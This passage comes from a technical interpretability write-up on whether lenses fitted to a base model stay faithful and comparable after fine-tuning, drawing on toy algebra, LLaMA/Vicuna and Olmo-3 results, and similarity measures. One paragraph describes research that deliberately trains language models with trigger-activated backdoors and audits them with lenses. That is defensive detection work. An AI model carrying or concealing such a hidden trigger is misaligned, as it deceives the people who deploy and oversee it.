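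A translator can also lower its loss by predicting a model's usual answer before the model has compared the options. For example, if the guaranteed payment is always option A, and the base and edited models choose it with average probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, two retrained lenses can differ by 0.223 nats at a layer that indicates only that a letter comes next. Presenting every pair in both orders would remove this shortcut for the letters but would leave other clues to the usual answer.

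The head can cause a similar problem. If fine-tuning only swaps the unembedding vectors of "A" and "B", the model's answer reverses although its hidden states stay the same at every layer. A reused lens with the edited head then shows a difference of 1.52 nats at this layer. With the base head, it shows no difference at any layer, including the last, after which the models' real outputs disagree.

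The next table collects the three main cases, with the head unchanged.

| What fine-tuning changes | Edited hidden state | Edited model's final P(A) | Reused lens, nats | Retrained lens, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a shift that later layers cancel | (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Uses a direction that the old translator ignores | (1, 1) | 0.12 | 0 | 1.52 |
| Changes only later layers | (1, 0) | 0.12 | 0 | 1.52 |

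### Why the two lenses disagree

The disagreement follows from a short piece of algebra. Write the log-odds that a translator reads from a hidden state as $w \cdot h + c$, where $w$ is the direction it measures and $c$ is a constant. Ignore the rescaling by normalisation and give both models the same head. The difference between the edited and base readouts with retrained translators is then

$$\underbrace{w_B \cdot (h_E - h_B)}_{\text{reused lens}} + \underbrace{(w_E - w_B) \cdot h_E + (c_E - c_B)}_{\text{change of translator}}$$

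A reused lens measures only the first term. Retraining adds the second, which is the effect of replacing the translator, evaluated at the edited model's hidden state. The two terms are $+2$ and $-2$ for the cancelled shift, and $0$ and $-4$ in both other cases.

The translator term has several possible sources. Later layers may treat the same state differently, or they may perform the same computation in new coordinates. Even if the later layers are unchanged, the best affine approximation can change because the edited model produces different hidden states. Two training runs also rarely produce exactly the same translator. The algebra does not show which of these is responsible, but a crossed measurement, which also applies the edited model's translators to the base model's states, helps calibrate the comparison.

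### What the training text has to contain

So far we have assumed that the translators already implement the right rule. To learn it from examples, a translator for two coordinates has to fit three numbers, a weight for each coordinate and an offset. That takes at least three hidden states that do not lie on one line. For hidden states with 4,096 dimensions, it takes at least 4,097 that do not all lie in a flat, lower-dimensional slice of the space. It is easy to collect that many tokens, but harder to find text whose hidden states vary along the relevant directions.

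In the cancelled-shift example, if every training input gave the edited model $h_1 = 2$ and $z = 2$, a translator could fit them perfectly by ignoring the hidden state and always returning 2. A second input with $h_1 = 1$ and $z = 0$ excludes this constant output and sets the rule for $h_1$ to $2h_1 - 2$.

The shift may also occur only on certain prompts, such as those about money. If the training text contains almost no such prompts, the retrained translator will stay close to $2h_1$ and show the same false 0.13 nats as the reused one. Even with enough examples, the retrained translator can subtract the shift on those prompts alone only if some other coordinate marks the topic. Retraining on general web text therefore does not guarantee high fidelity at the answer position of a forced choice.

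For a translator to learn the new direction's coefficient, the training text must include inputs with different values of $h_2$. If $h_2$ is 1 on every input to the edited model, the rules $2h_1 - 4h_2$ and $2h_1 - 4$ both give the correct readout on that model, so training could produce either one. But if the researcher later applies the translator to the base model, where $h_2 = 0$, the second rule gives $-2$ instead of 2.

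The base translator has the same difficulty. The base model's later layers may always have been set to respond to $h_2$ with a weight of $-4$, but the translator could not have learned this if no training input activated that coordinate. Belrose and colleagues start each translator at the identity and apply a mild weight decay, so an unused coordinate may keep roughly the weight that the output head gives it, which this example takes to be zero. A reused lens can therefore miss a reversal even if fine-tuning left every later layer unchanged. The same lens would have detected the reversal if its training text had included inputs that activate $h_2$.

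When only later layers change, a retrained lens can learn the new relation between $h_1$ and the target $z$ only if $h_1$ varies in the training data and the targets come from the edited model. A single state with $h_1 = 1$ and $z = -2$ fits both $z = -2h_1$ and a constant $z = -2$. Adding a second state with $h_1 = -1$ and $z = 2$ rules out the constant.

Even if two coordinates vary, a translator's training data cannot separate their effects if they always move together. Suppose that $h_2$ equals $h_1$ throughout the base model's training text. The rules $2h_1$ and $h_1 + h_2$ then fit equally well, although the later layers use only $h_1$. If the translator learns $h_1 + h_2$ and fine-tuning then changes a state from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$, the model's answer stays the same, but the reused readout falls from 0.88 to 0.73. The lens shows a difference of 0.07 nats because the translator's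 rule matched the later layers only while $h_1$ and $h_2$ were equal.

Something similar may happen between layers of a single model. When Belrose and colleagues applied Pythia 12B translators to layers they had not been trained on, the transfer penalty was higher from a layer with the two outlier dimensions to a layer without them than in the reverse direction. One plausible reason is that a translator learns to rely on large dimensions, or to correct for them, and then makes the same adjustment where they are absent. Fine-tuning could cause a similar problem by removing a feature as well as by adding one.

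### Comparability against fidelity

Reusing a lens makes the two models easier to compare. If the base head is also used for both, identical hidden states must produce identical readouts, so a nonzero divergence means that the states differ. A divergence of zero doesn't show that the states are identical, because the translator may ignore the direction in which they differ. Belrose and colleagues suggest using transferred lenses to monitor how representations change during fine-tuning, which is the kind of task where comparability matters most.

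A retrained lens is better for estimating what the edited model will predict, because its translator has learned how that model's later layers usually transform a hidden state. If two well-trained lenses give different readouts, their forecasts of the final prediction differ, but the hidden states may still be the same.

A faithful lens can also make a change harder to locate. In the example, the retrained lens has perfect translators, so it shows exactly the divergence between the models' final outputs in all three cases. A perfect lens would show the same result at every layer from which the final output is predictable, so the curve would be flat. Real curves rise, partly because early hidden states lack information that attention brings in later. Some of that rise therefore reflects how predictable each model's final output has become, and a researcher could mistake it for the preference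 emerging at those layers.

A readout can be useful even when it doesn't match the model's final output. Dalton used the Jacobian lens with the base head to read the hidden states of all four Olmo-3 checkpoints just before the result in "6+8+1=15". Every readout gave more probability to 14, the subtotal without the carried 1, than to 15, which came next in the supplied text (0.368 versus 0.075 in the base model). These readouts predict the text poorly, but they may show an intermediate quantity that a lens trained to match the final output would be more likely to miss.

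Using both lenses is more informative than choosing one, as long as the researcher also compares the hidden states directly. For both the new direction and the change in later layers, the reused lens shows 0 and the retrained lens shows 1.52 nats. The distance between the hidden states distinguishes the two cases, since it is 1 for the new direction and 0 for the change in later layers.

KL divergence does not show the direction of a change, so the researcher also needs to check which answer each lens ranks higher. Suppose fine-tuning adds the shift to $h_1$, and later layers cancel it and reverse the answer. The KL divergence is 0.13 nats with the reused lens and 1.52 with the retrained lens, so both show a difference. But the reused lens gives A a probability of 0.98, even though the fine-tuned model now answers B.

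## What direct tests of reused lenses have found

Only tests on real models can show how often a reused lens fails, and there are few of them. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues compared a reused tuned lens with a retrained one on a single pair of models and found that the reused lens did not perform much worse on average. In 2026, Dalton applied a different kind of lens to three fine-tuned versions of one model. At one position in the text, the lens ranked the next token about second with one output head and tens of thousands of places down with another.

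### From LLaMA to Vicuna

The 2023 test used LLaMA 13B as the base model and Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA to follow instructions, as the edited model. Belrose and colleagues trained a tuned lens on each model, using a subsample of RedPajama, an open reconstruction of LLaMA's training data, for both. They then copied the LLaMA translators to Vicuna, kept Vicuna's own unembedding, and measured the KL divergence between the readout at each layer and Vicuna's final prediction. In the notation of the previous section, they compared $R(E,B,E)$ with $R(E,E,E)$. They also measured Vicuna's logit lens.

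On RedPajama text, the divergence of the reused lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of the retrained lens. On the test set of Anthropic's Helpful Harmless conversations, there was no significant difference between the two. The paper also reports that reused lenses do substantially better than the logit lens, so a researcher who cannot train a new lens is probably better off reusing the old translators than using none.

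Assuming an average of four bytes per token, 0.3 bits per byte is 1.2 bits per token, or about 0.83 nats per token. The average varies with the tokenizer and the text. At the bytes-per-token ratio that *The Pile* gives for GPT-2's tokenizer, the result is about 0.71 nats per token.

It helps to know what an increase of this kind measures. Both lenses are scored against the same endpoint $P$, so the part of the divergence that depends only on $P$ cancels, and the average increase is

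$$\mathbb{E}_x \sum_v P(v)\, \ln \frac{Q_{\text{retrained}}(v)}{Q_{\text{reused}}(v)}$$

where each $Q$ is a lens's readout. An increase of 0.83 nats means that the reused lens typically gives the tokens Vicuna is likely to produce less than half the probability that the retrained lens gives them (a factor of 0.44, as a geometric average). In the preference example, the two models' final predictions differ by 0.223 nats. The extra error in the worst case is nearly four times as large as the difference the researcher hopes to locate, although it is an average over general text and may be much smaller, or larger, at the answer position.

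The reused lens did relatively better on conversations, even though Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it for chat. The lenses' training text may explain this. On RedPajama, the retrained lens was tested on the kind of hidden states it was trained on, so it had its full advantage. Conversations were outside both lenses' training text, so the retrained lens's training on Vicuna with general text may have helped less. A lens trained on Vicuna's hidden states during conversations might have beaten both, but the test did not include one. The tie therefore suggests only that retraining on general text brings little benefit for reading chats.

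A tie also doesn't show how good either lens is. If both readouts at some layer are 3 nats from Vicuna's final prediction, the penalty for reuse is zero, but neither lens is much use at that layer.

### What a low average penalty can hide

Belrose and colleagues found that LLaMA's translators still predict Vicuna's output fairly well. They draw a broader conclusion than their measurements support, that fine-tuning has little effect on the representations a tuned lens uses and that practitioners therefore have less need to train new lenses.

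In the two-coordinate model, if fine-tuning adds 1 to $h_1$ and the later layers don't cancel the shift, the edited model and the base translator both give A a probability of 0.98. The penalty is zero even though the hidden state has moved far along the direction the translator uses. A low penalty means that the old rule from hidden state to prediction still holds, which supports reusing the lens, but it doesn't show that the hidden states were unchanged.

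Two lenses can also have the same error but give very different predictions. Suppose the edited model's final prediction is an even split between "A" and "B". If the reused lens gives "A" a probability of 0.8 and the retrained lens gives it 0.2, each is 0.223 nats from the final prediction. The penalty is again zero, but a researcher would draw opposite conclusions about which option the model favours at that layer.

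The averaging is a bigger worry for the preference example. Suppose a reused lens has an average penalty of only 0.01 nats per token over a million tokens. This could mean a penalty of 0.01 nats everywhere, which would hardly matter. It could equally mean a penalty of 10 nats on 1,000 tokens and none on the other 999,000:

$$0.001 \times 10 + 0.999 \times 0 = 0.01$$

With a penalty of 10 nats on a nearly certain token, the reused lens gives that token about 1/22,000 of the probability that the retrained lens gives it. At four bytes per token, the average of 0.01 nats is about 0.004 bits per byte, roughly one eightieth of the worst case for Vicuna. A corpus average could therefore look excellent even if an error ruins every readout at the answer position.

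Forced choices are rare in general text, and each has only one answer position. If one token in 10,000 were an answer position and the reused lens had a penalty of 5 nats on each, these tokens would add only 0.0005 nats to the average. Conversely, the 0.83 nats for Vicuna might come mostly from other tokens, with hardly any penalty where the model picks a letter. Determining the penalty at answer positions requires measuring it there directly, not averaging over general text.

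Vicuna's fine-tuning was also broad, teaching a base model to behave as a general chat assistant. Narrow fine-tuning may leave a lens almost as good as before on RedPajama but much worse on choices between a payment and a gamble, just as training on privacy damaged the probes for private information most.

Finally, Belrose and colleagues' 2023 test measured fidelity (how well each lens predicted Vicuna's output) but not comparability between models. They did not use the lenses to find the layer at which LLaMA and Vicuna start to differ, so their result cannot show whether a reused or a retrained lens would have located that layer correctly.

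### How a Jacobian lens differs from a tuned lens

Dalton's test used the Jacobian lens, so it is worth setting out how that lens works before asking what his results imply for translators. Imagine nudging the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries some of it to later positions. For a small nudge, a matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian) gives the resulting change in the final hidden state at each position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages this matrix over positions and over a thousand prompts that resemble pretraining text:

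$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The readout then uses the model's output head in the usual way:

$$\text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{Norm}[J_\ell h_\ell]\, W_U\big)$$

Like a tuned lens, the Jacobian-based lens applies one square matrix per layer, and setting the matrix to the identity gives the logit lens. A trained translator can rely on features that only correlate with the final prediction, whereas the Jacobian estimates the hidden state's causal effect, to a first approximation and on average over contexts.

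The readouts also mean different things. A tuned lens estimates the next token, while a Jacobian lens ranks the words that a hidden state disposes the model to produce, now or later in the text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the Jacobian lens brought up "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Distance from the model's final output therefore measures the error of a tuned lens, which is trained to match that output, but it can't show whether a differing Jacobian-lens readout is useful or wrong. In roughly the first third of the layers, Jacobian-lens readouts are mostly noise.

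Unlike a tuned lens, the Jacobian lens has no offset, and this matters for reuse. In the earlier case, fine-tuning adds 1 to $h_1$ and later layers subtract it again, so that $z = 2(h_1 - 1)$. The derivative with respect to $h_1$ is still 2, as in the base model, so refitting the Jacobian lens would change nothing. Ignoring normalisation, it would still show the false difference of 0.13 nats that retraining a tuned lens removes. But if fine-tuning changes only the later layers, so that $z = -2h_1$, the derivative changes from 2 to $-2$, and refitting either lens reveals the reversal. Tests of a reused Jacobian lens are therefore relevant to tuned lenses, but neither its failures nor its successes necessarily apply to them.

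The Jacobian lens is also new, and it did worse than the logit lens in an independent attempt to reproduce it on GPT-2 small. It ranked the model's own next token lower at all 11 layers tested, and it also did worse on the following five tokens. The attempt fitted the lens on at most 150 sequences, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so the result may not apply to larger models. It is still a reason to check the lens on each base model before reusing it on an edited one.

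### Three Olmo-3 checkpoints and two output heads

Dalton studied Olmo-3-7B, whose developers have released checkpoints from successive stages of post-training. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of responses, one preferred over the other. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program verifies as correct.

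The lens was fitted to the base model on 616 sequences of general text, each 128 tokens long. Dalton applied it to all three checkpoints without refitting. With a Jacobian in place of the translator, the readouts to compare are $R(E,B,E)$ and $R(E,B,B)$, which can differ only because of the head.

The readouts come from 30 short passages of written-out addition, taken from 23 problems, in which a model adds a carried digit, such as "8+1 (carry) = 9". The SFT checkpoint wrote 16 of the passages and the final checkpoint wrote 14. Dalton chose passages that strongly influenced what followed, as measured by blocking the model's attention to them, so they are not a random sample.

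Dalton then ran each checkpoint on the same text and recorded the lens's rank for the actual next token at two positions, immediately before the carried digit and immediately before the result. The table gives the ranks at layer 23, with rank 1 being the best.

| Position | Checkpoint | Median rank, own head | Median rank, base head | Base head better, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the carried digit | SFT | 1,136 | 1.5 | 26 |
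| | DPO | 33,643 | 2 | 30 |
| | Final | 49,591 | 2 | 30 |
| Before the result | SFT | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| | DPO | 1.5 | 1 | 14 |
| | Final | 2 | 1 | 15 |

Just before the result, the base head and the checkpoints' own heads nearly agree, and most of the cases in which the base head was not better were ties. Just before the carried digit, readouts from the checkpoints' own heads are useless for identifying the next token. The two positions are only a few tokens apart in "8+1 (carry) = 9", so a researcher who validated the lens only before the result would have had no warning about the problem before the carried digit.

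These ranks also show roughly how large an error at a single position can be. A token at rank $r$ has a probability of at most $1/r$, because $r - 1$ other tokens are at least as likely. At rank 49,591, its probability is at most about 0.00002. If the checkpoint was almost certain of that token, the readout would be at least about 10.8 nats from the checkpoint's final prediction. This only illustrates the scale, since a Jacobian lens is not designed to match the final prediction, but it is close to the 10 nats in the invented average above.

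Dalton's explanation is that a lens from the base model and a head from a post-trained one can be poorly matched at some positions. This could happen if post-training makes the last few layers add a large vector to the hidden state at certain positions and adjusts the head to allow for it. The old lens stands in for the base model's last layers, so it wouldn't add that vector, but the new head would still correct for it. This mechanism is speculative, but it would explain why a head works well inside its own model and fails behind a reused lens.

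The mismatch was also worst where post-training had changed the model most. Dalton compared successive checkpoints directly and found that both their hidden states and their Jacobian-lens readouts differed most just before the carried digit at layer 23, the latest of the three layers examined. The change from SFT to DPO was much larger than that from DPO to the final checkpoint. The median ranks with the checkpoints' own heads follow the same order, increasing thirtyfold at the DPO stage and by about half after it. Three checkpoints from one training run are too few to establish a rule.

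Both this result and the LLaMA-to-Vicuna result, in which old translators worked well with the new model's head, could easily hold for the same model, because the two tests differ in several ways. Vicuna went through one kind of fine-tuning, and the later Olmo checkpoints went through two or three. Belrose and colleagues trained affine translators to match a prediction, while Dalton used averaged derivatives. The 2023 figures are also averages over whole collections of text, so a failure confined to the token before a carried digit would barely change them.

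### Whether a better rank means a truer readout

The ranks in the table only partly support the conclusion that the base head gives the correct readout and the checkpoint's own head a false one. If one head ranks the next token near 50,000th and another ranks it second from the same hidden state, the first readout has clearly lost information that the hidden state still contains.

But this test scores each readout against the next token of a supplied text, which may differ from the token the checkpoint would have generated. The DPO checkpoint generated none of the 30 passages. If it would have continued a passage differently, a faithful readout would have received a worse rank than an unfaithful one that happened to match the text. The fidelity measure for a tuned lens avoids this problem because it compares each readout with the model's own final prediction.

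A lens can also get good ranks by favouring a common token. When someone adds two numbers, the carry is never more than 1, so the carried digit in these passages is probably "1" nearly every time. A lens that placed "1" near the top after any plus sign would score very well before the carried digit, regardless of the hidden state. The same objection arose in the GPT-2 experiments, where a lens tended to favour certain common tokens. Measuring the rank of "1" at similar positions where no carry follows would control for this.

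One of Dalton's examples shows that a fairly good rank may mean little. In "8+1 (carry) = 9", the final checkpoint's hidden state just before the carried digit, decoded with the lens and the base head, gives its five highest probabilities to variants of the word "carry", with the top one at 0.074. The digit "1" ranks 82nd, with a probability of 0.00056. The readout fits the position's role but doesn't identify the number. Just before the result, the same lens and head give "9" a probability of 0.848.

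The results before the "=" answer are better evidence that the base head works, because the target there varies from passage to passage and a fixed preference for one digit would not produce a median rank of 1. But the choice of head also mattered least for these results, since the checkpoints' own heads can mostly read the checkpoints there too.

Dalton still prefers the base model's head for comparing checkpoints, partly because the lens also came from the base model, and treats the readouts as approximate descriptions. This is a reasonable way to keep the readouts comparable, but they don't reflect changes in a checkpoint's own head.

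The missing comparison is a Jacobian lens refitted to each checkpoint and decoded with that checkpoint's head. If this refitted lens ranked the carried digit near the top, the old lens would be the likely cause of the poor ranks. If the ranks stayed in the tens of thousands, the cause would be something else, perhaps using an average derivative at those positions at all. Even a good rank would not show whether the model uses the information the lens decodes, and Dalton's attempts to control the carry by swapping activations mostly failed.

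### Kinds of fine-tuning without a direct test

Researchers already reuse lenses on other kinds of edited model. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B to contain backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They made some versions with full fine-tuning and others with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. To search for the backdoors, they decoded the differences between each version and the base model into words.

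Petrowitsch and colleagues always decode with the base model's lens and the base model's head. They call the head the "conservative choice" because a fixed head cannot create a signal of its own, and they point out that an auditor always has the base model. Reusing the lens also saves computation, since it only has to be fitted once per base model. Fitting a Jacobian lens takes one backward pass per dimension of the hidden state for every prompt. With 4,096 dimensions and a thousand prompts, that is about four million passes, though they can be run in batches. Their method relies on reuse, but they do not test it by comparing the reused lens with one refitted to a fine-tuned version.

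No published test seems to compare a reused tuned lens with a retrained one on a model fine-tuned with LoRA, preference training or reinforcement learning. The two tests above provide only indirect evidence. If LoRA leaves the output head unchanged, there can be no mismatch between an old lens and a new head, but the hidden states and later layers can still change. For preference training and reinforcement learning, the closest evidence comes from the Olmo-3 checkpoints, but it is based on a different lens, one arithmetic task and 30 selected passages.

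The missing test for the model that prefers a guaranteed payment would be fairly simple. Researchers would train a second tuned lens on the edited model, including some forced choices in the training text. They would then score both lenses against the edited model's final prediction at the answer position, using prompts that neither lens had seen. They should report the penalty for each prompt and layer, since a single average could hide the failures that matter.

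## How far fine-tuning moves the hidden states a translator reads

Before trusting a reused lens, a researcher can measure how much fine-tuning has changed the hidden states that the lens decodes. This takes much less compute than training a second lens, because the researcher only has to run the base and fine-tuned models on the same text and compare their hidden states at each layer. The comparison can reveal that a lens is working on unfamiliar inputs, but it can't confirm that the readouts are correct.

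### Mean, covariance and similarity measures

The simplest measure is the shift in a layer's mean hidden state, $\|\mu_E - \mu_B\|$, where $\mu_B$ and $\mu_E$ are averages over many tokens for the base and fine-tuned models. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this distance to compare fine-tuning methods. Zhao, Gong and colleagues measured it in the 64-layer model OLMo2-32B in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). It stayed below 1 at most layers but exceeded 12 at the end of the network.

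A distance doesn't tell us how far a readout will move. Ignoring normalisation, the shift changes the reused lens's average gap between "A" and "B" by

$$(A_\ell^\top u) \cdot (\mu_E - \mu_B)$$

The dot product of the shift and the lens's direction is easy to compute and gives the change in the gap in logits. A shift of 12 at right angles to that direction therefore leaves the gap unchanged, but a much smaller shift along it may matter.

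Hidden states can also keep the same mean but spread out differently. A covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Belrose and colleagues compare covariance matrices using the Frobenius cosine similarity:

$$\frac{\langle \Sigma_B, \Sigma_E \rangle_F}{\|\Sigma_B\|_F \, \|\Sigma_E\|_F}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices. Each norm in the denominator is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if the matrices differ only in overall scale. Belrose and colleagues used the formula to compare layers of one model, but it works equally well for the same layer of two models.

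A coordinate with very large variance can hide changes in the others. Suppose three uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 1,000, 1 and 1 in the base model, and fine-tuning raises the last to 9. The similarity is still 0.99997, but it drops to 0.78 if the large coordinate is excluded. It is therefore worth computing the similarity both with and without outlier dimensions, as Belrose and colleagues did for Pythia 12B.

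The covariance matrix would also stay the same if fine-tuning turned every hidden state $h$ into $-h$. In the two-coordinate model from earlier, the state $(1, 0)$ would become $(-1, 0)$, and the reused lens would give A a probability of 0.12 instead of 0.88.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure in studies of fine-tuning, has a similar weakness. It computes how similar the hidden states of every pair of inputs are within each model, then compares the two sets of similarities. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses CKA because it does not pass through the output head, and interprets a value of 1 as an unchanged representation. But CKA also equals 1 if fine-tuning rotates all the hidden states together. Suppose the rotation is 90 degrees, so that $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0, 1)$, and the later layers adjust.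 The edited model still gives A a probability of 0.88, but the reused lens computes $2h_1 = 0$ and gives A a probability of 0.5. A high CKA is therefore not enough to justify reusing a lens, though a low one is still a warning.

### Very large activations and the output head

For some tokens, a few coordinates of the hidden state are very large, and when one of these changes, normalisation rescales all the others. A translator may reduce this effect if it has learned to shrink the large coordinate.

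Instruction tuning often changes the largest activations little. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that they kept largely the same sizes and positions in the chat versions of LLaMA2 and Mistral models, but disappeared from the newline token in Mixtral-8x7B. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak of 7,968 in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. At 7B, the peak was 13,248 in the text-only model but 8,256 in the version that also processes images. The peak for the whole network would not reveal a change at one kind of token, as in Mixtral, so a researcher should also check which tokens have the large values.

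The output head usually changes little as well. In *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer*, Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić (2024) compared the token vectors of Mistral-7B-Instruct with those of its base model and found an average cosine similarity of 98.6% across input and output vectors. When they put the base model's vectors into the Instruct model, its score on a conversation benchmark rose slightly, from 7.33 to 7.48 out of 10.

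For a forced choice, though, a similarity of 98.6% may not be high enough. At that similarity, each vector can move by about 17% of its length. If the vectors for "A" and "B" have equal lengths and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the difference $u$ between them is only about 45% as long as either one. In the worst case, the two movements together change $u$ by three quarters of its length. Researchers should therefore compare $u$ itself in the two models, along with the learned scales of the final normalisation. Dalton's results from Olmo-3, where the choice of head moved the next token by tens of thousands of ranks, show why an average over the vocabulary isn't enough.

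### Where hidden states change most

Supervised fine-tuning seems to change the last layers most. In OLMo2-32B, Zhao and colleagues found that CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the final layer. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers of four models, with CKA values of about 0.7 to 0.9. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning OLMo2-13B changed its attention weights about twice as much in the final layer as in the early ones.

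In early and middle layers, a reused lens receives states much like those it was trained on, which helps comparability between the base and fine-tuned models. Its fidelity to the fine-tuned model's output can still fall there, because the later layers have changed.

The pattern also varies with the model and the training. *PRISM* (2026) studied mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final tuning, in three models. Granite-3.3 changed most at its output layer on maths problems, LLaMA-3.1 changed most on web text, and Nemotron-H changed across a wide range of later middle layers. Reinforcement learning after mid-training changed the hidden states very little, with CKA above 0.998 at every layer. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at similar accuracy on the new task. Similarity to the base model, measured with a variant of CKA that considers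 only neighbouring inputs, was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. Dalton's checkpoints also changed less during reinforcement learning than in the stage before it.

The test text can affect the measured shift as much as the training method does. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar activations on web text but differed in later layers on instructions, so measuring only on web text would have missed the difference. Averaging can also hide changes. Zhao and colleagues and *PRISM* average each text's hidden states into a single vector before computing CKA, so a large change at one answer position could have little effect on an average over hundreds of tokens.

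### Covariance similarity and the transfer penalty

The best evidence connecting these measures to lens errors comes from Pythia 12B. Belrose and colleagues applied each layer's translator to the hidden states of every other layer and measured the expected increase in cross-entropy loss, which they called the transfer penalty. Penalties were low overall, especially between nearby layers, and tended to be lower where covariance similarity was higher (Spearman correlation −0.78).

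As mentioned earlier, losing the two outlier dimensions degraded a translator's performance more than gaining them did. Frobenius similarity can't account for this asymmetry because it gives the same value whichever matrix comes first. If the asymmetry also holds between models, a base lens should degrade more when fine-tuning removes an outlier than when it adds one. Mixtral's newline token would be a natural test case.

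The Pythia result doesn't establish that a base lens will work on any edited model whose covariance matrices resemble the base model's, though this is a reasonable hypothesis. The main reason is that all the layers in that test belong to one model, so the hidden states at layers 10 and 12 pass through the same later layers to the same output. In an edited model, the later layers may have changed, and the covariance at layer 10 doesn't reflect such changes.

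Distance between layers may also explain much of the correlation. Distant layers have less similar covariances and more computation between them, and either could raise the penalty. Comparing layer 10 of a base model with layer 10 of its fine-tuned version removes this distance, so the correlation could be weaker. Covariances may also differ much less between two versions of a model than between distant layers, and a rank correlation measured across layers doesn't establish how large a difference is safe within that smaller range.

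Testing the hypothesis would require covariance similarities and transfer penalties for many pairs of models, but the LLaMA-to-Vicuna comparison gives penalties for only one. Until someone runs that test, covariance similarity is most useful for deciding which layers and prompts to check first.

### What sparse autoencoders add

Sparse autoencoders provide indirect evidence about whether a base model's translators can be reused. A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned dictionary. If a dictionary learned from the base model also reconstructs the fine-tuned model's hidden states, fine-tuning has probably not moved them into entirely new directions.

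In 2024, researchers tested autoencoders trained on base models on the hidden states of the chat versions. The autoencoders reconstructed middle-layer states well for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but failed for Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much. Even for Mistral and Qwen, they failed on hidden states with exceptionally large norms, which occurred at less than 1% of tokens, including start-of-text markers and newlines.

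A second study found that an autoencoder trained on base Gemma-2b reconstructed the hidden states of a version fine-tuned to write Python less accurately than guessing the average hidden state would. An autoencoder trained on base Mistral-7B still worked fairly well after the model was fine-tuned on mathematics. The average cosine similarity between base and fine-tuned hidden states was 0.67 for Gemma and 0.96 for Mistral, so measuring it would have predicted which autoencoder failed. With only two pairs of models, this could be a coincidence.

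Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, ran a broader test on six models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained autoencoders on the base models at three depths and measured the share of variance their reconstructions left unexplained. Switching from pretraining text to chat text increased that share by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. If translators behave the same way, training the base lens on more suitable text could help more than retraining it on the fine-tuned model.

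The reconstructions were good even though many hidden states had moved. On identical pretraining text, the base and chat models' hidden states had a cosine similarity below 0.9 for 13% to 17% of tokens. For these tokens, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either state were active in both. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate, instead of creating new ones. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, only 5 of the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful instructions in the chat model were also among the top 64 in the base model.

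Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct lens readout, because an autoencoder selects features separately for each hidden state, while a translator always applies the same matrix. In the earlier example of the ignored direction, a dictionary with one feature for $h_1$ and another for $h_2$ would reconstruct the edited model's hidden state perfectly, but the reused lens would still miss the switch from A to B.

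Reconstruction scores also add up errors over all directions, while the gap between two letters depends on just one. If the variance were spread evenly over 4,096 directions, losing one completely would leave only 0.02% of it unexplained. Some studies also insert the reconstruction into the chat model and check whether its predictions get worse. This test is more demanding, but it uses the chat model's own later layers, whereas a reused lens relies on a rule learned from the base model's later layers.

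### What to expect from different kinds of fine-tuning

A hidden state depends only on the input and the layers before it. If a developer trains only layers 25 to 32 of a 32-layer model, the hidden states after layers 1 to 24 are identical in both models on the same input. A reused lens with the base head must give identical readouts at those layers, so any divergence beyond rounding error indicates a bug. In models like GPT-2, however, one matrix both embeds tokens and scores them, so training the head changes every layer's hidden states. The inputs must also be identical. If each model continues its own text, the hidden states can differ from the first token on which the models disagree.

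Chat templates make it harder to give both models the same input. A template surrounds each message with special tokens that mark who is speaking, and these tokens may be rare or absent in the web text used to train a lens. The answer position comes directly after them. Because base models lack templates, Galichin and colleagues took the chat model's hidden state at the template's last token but the base model's at a newline. That suited their study of refusals, but in a lens comparison it would mix the effect of changing the prompt with the effect of changing the model. Using the template for both models avoids this problem but gives the base model unfamiliar input. The choice can also affect the KL comparison.

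Narrow fine-tuning, such as training a preference for guaranteed payments, seems to change hidden states on unrelated text as well as on relevant tokens. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. They subtracted the original model's middle-layer hidden states from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts, then averaged the differences. Decoding the averages revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the decoded tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

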